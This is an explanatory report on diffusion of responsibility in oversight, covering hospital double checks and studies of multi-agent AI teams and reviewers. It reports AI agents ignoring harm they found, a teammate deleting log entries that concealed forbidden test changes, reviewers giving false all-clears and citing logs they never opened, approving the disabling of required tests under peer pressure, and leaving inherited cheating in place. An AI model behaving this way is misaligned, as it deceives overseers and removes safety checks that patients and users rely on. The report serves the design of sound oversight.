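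Outside the laboratory, extra bystanders may make it more likely that someone intervenes. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that many experiments fit a pattern in which the share of people who help falls in proportion to 1/*n*, as in the table's first case. But it adds that diffusion of responsibility can't explain every result, because some bystanders said afterwards that they hadn't expected anyone else to step in.

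Professional reviewers don't always put in less effort when others share the work. In the code inspections that Porter and colleagues ran, individuals found about as many defects in teams of four as in pairs. An organization therefore has to measure how its own reviewers respond to reviewing alongside others.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses nearly always complied, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer.

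Double-checking was associated with 29% lower odds of an error when nurses chose to do it, but had no significant association with errors when the rules required it. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile, but the data don't establish this, because those who volunteer for a second check may be more careful anyway. The estimate for required checks is also compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, which is too few to show much about whether independent checks work.

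Other evidence mildly favours double checks but is thin. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double checks caught more errors than single checks in a simulation. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. A review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found the evidence insufficient to show a benefit.

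The quality of the first checker may also matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier experiments in which people made less effort when they followed a highly reliable partner but not a moderately reliable one, and sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. An organization that puts a good AI monitor ahead of a human reviewer should watch for a drop in the reviewer's effort. Hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own would keep the check independent.

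The required checks were expensive for what they achieved. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, which is 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

The most detailed evidence on AI agents comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

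Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, because the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

In the basic team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's safety score was about 59 points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

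Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap:

- **Group chat.** All nine agents could raise problems in a shared channel.
- **Review.** Every part needed approval from a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager. In a second version, reviewers also had to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Responsibility for everyone.** Each coder was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and had to fix any problem they saw, whoever had written the code.
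- **Escalation to the manager.** Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
- **Designated safety lead.** The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file.
- **Safety document.** The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work.

None of the review arrangements closed the gap, even the one that gave every coder a dedicated reviewer. Neither did making everyone responsible or escalating to the manager. Designating a lead worked much better, without adding anyone to the team. This is strong evidence for naming one owner, because when everyone was responsible, the coders also had permission to fix one another's code.

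The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the basic team. It also covers a second task, described below, in which the agents built a news recommender.

| Arrangement | Sepsis, Mythos Preview | Sepsis, all five models | News recommender, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +59 | +24 | +12 |
| Group chat | +54 | +13 | +4 |
| Safety document | +54 | +15 | +5 |
| Safety lead | +79 | +26 | +2 |
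| Safety lead and document | +84 | +32 | +9 |

Group chat helped Mythos Preview greatly but had no effect on Opus 4.6, and the lead alone had no effect on Opus 4.1. The lead and document together were the most reliable choice across models.

A gain of 84 points means the basic Mythos Preview team caught at most 16% of sepsis cases on average. The single agent scored 59 points higher, so it caught at most about 75%, well short of the 95% target. Copying the behaviour of a single agent is therefore a modest goal. The safety score also ignores false alarms, so a program that treated every patient would score 100%. Some of the improvement may come from treating more people rather than from better judgment about who is ill.

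### Looking, finding and fixing

To see why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of each run. It recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any saw that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any then tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the program and less likely to find harm. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

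The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by how the groups behaved. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams. The gap fell to 18 points after allowing for whether anyone tested the program, to 17 after also allowing for whether anyone found harm, and to 4 after also allowing for whether anyone tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They also accounted for 76% of the benefit of a safety lead, but only 6% of the benefit of the safety document, which probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

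This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between arrangements. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, and runs that included an attempt to fix the program may have differed from the others in other ways. The AI model that labelled the transcripts was also shown each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

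In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly false, so safety again conflicted with a business goal. Four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points between the team and the single agent, but Mythos Preview had a gap of only 3 points, which its large gap on the sepsis task would not have predicted.

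The safety lead alone barely helped here, and the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. One likely reason is that agents in the basic teams discovered harm in only 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a convincing explanation for the sepsis result but not for this one.

The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from waste management at a car plant to evading sanctions. An AI judge scored how ethical the proposals were. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead, who had authority over the team but sat outside its chain of command, raised the team score above the single agent's. Scores were highest with both the ethics lead and a safety document. There were also some gaps in scores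 with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other models.

These agents were building a product rather than overseeing one from outside. They had a budget to meet, while an auditor may have no stake in the cost, so an organization shouldn't expect a 59-point gap among its auditors. The problem with dividing the work is more likely to carry over to auditors. If one auditor reads the code, another reads the logs and a third tests the model, all three can do their own jobs well without anyone checking how the parts work together. An outside overseer also usually lacks the safety lead's power to change the system, so the organization would have to provide some other way to act on a finding.

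### Reviewing colleagues' work

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, describes how review inside a team can fail on the same kinds of task. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run on the recommender, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

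In the consulting teams, some agents did object by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then left these agents out of the discussion, so they had less influence on the final proposal. Noticing a problem wasn't enough, because nobody had to answer the objection.

The gap depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained on the recommender task. The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large gaps on the sepsis task with newer Claude models and a differently organized team, so better models don't reliably solve the problem.

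*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how review changes as a team grows. An AI agent had to review a piece of code and a test log from every teammate. One teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. The researchers counted a false all-clear when the reviewer made a claim about every log without opening them all and did not report the deletion.

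| Reviewer | 1 teammate | 4 teammates | 8 teammates | 16 teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

In one run, Opus 5.5 opened four of the 16 logs, then cited particular entries in a log it had never opened.

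The main cause was the amount of work, although this looks like diffusion of responsibility. With 16 teammates and only four pieces of code to review, the two Claude models gave no false all-clears in 16 runs. With four teammates and 16 pieces of code, they gave 27 in 56 runs. With 16 teammates and 16 pieces of code, they gave 41 in 56 runs, so the number of teammates may also have had some effect. However, a planned comparison found little difference between having all 16 teammates take part and having 12 of them away.

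Across the five models, reviewers reported the deletion in all 186 runs in which they opened the altered log, and in none of the 138 in which they didn't. More reviewers could therefore help here if each has particular logs to read. Four reviewers with four logs each would read the same 16 logs, and neither Claude model gave a false all-clear with only four logs. If all four shared responsibility for all 16, they might each open the first few and leave the rest. Opus and Fable reported the deletion in six of six runs when the altered log was first, but in one of six when it was tenth.

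Colleagues can also put pressure on a reviewer. When one teammate asked Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required test, it agreed in 22% of runs. When four or more teammates backed the request, it agreed in 43–48%. With 15 neutral teammates it agreed in only 8%, so the pressure came from their support, not from the size of the team. (Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use the term "bystander effect" for a similar kind of conformity.)

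### Choosing an owner

The whole-system check needs one named owner, who may be a person or an AI agent. Other overseers can each check a part, but the owner confirms that every part has a named overseer, runs the complete system and decides what to do about the findings. The owner should also keep a list of what each overseer opened. With AI overseers, the organization can compare that list with the record of the files they accessed, which would have exposed every false all-clear in the test above.

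The owner also needs time to look for failures. In a smaller study of six models, Wu and colleagues found that agents that didn't help with a neglected task had almost always not noticed it. When they noticed, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy ones. An overseer who already has a full workload could therefore miss failures even when responsible for acting on them.

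An owner who finds a failure needs the authority to act on it. The safety lead in the sepsis teams could change any file, and the ethics lead could overrule the team. An outside auditor probably shouldn't edit the system, but could be allowed to pause a test or block a release until someone answers the finding in writing. In the Hugging Face case, an owner would have needed to hear about the agents' message board in May and have the power to keep the tests from resuming in July. The owner should not report to the person whose deadline a pause would delay, and a majority of colleagues should not be able to overrule a safety finding.

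A single owner is also a single point of failure. One remedy is a deputy who takes over if the owner hasn't recorded a decision by a deadline, such as 24 hours after a serious alert. With a deadline, the deputy doesn't have to guess whether the owner is dealing with the problem. If the owner acts on 90% of alerts and the deputy on 80% of those the owner misses, together they act on 98%. The owner may relax because the deputy is there, but the pair would do worse than the original owner alone only if the owner acted on fewer than half of the alerts.

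When work passes to a new owner, the new owner should recheck important conclusions and reopen any finding that the previous owner noticed but didn't resolve. Wu and colleagues had leading models take over work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models handled the work properly in 81% of runs, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. Some recognized the cheating but left it in place.

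An organization can test its oversight as a whole by planting a failure that appears only when the parts run together, then measuring how long someone takes to stop the system. If an overseer reports the failure within an hour but the system is still running a week later, hiring another overseer won't fix the delay.
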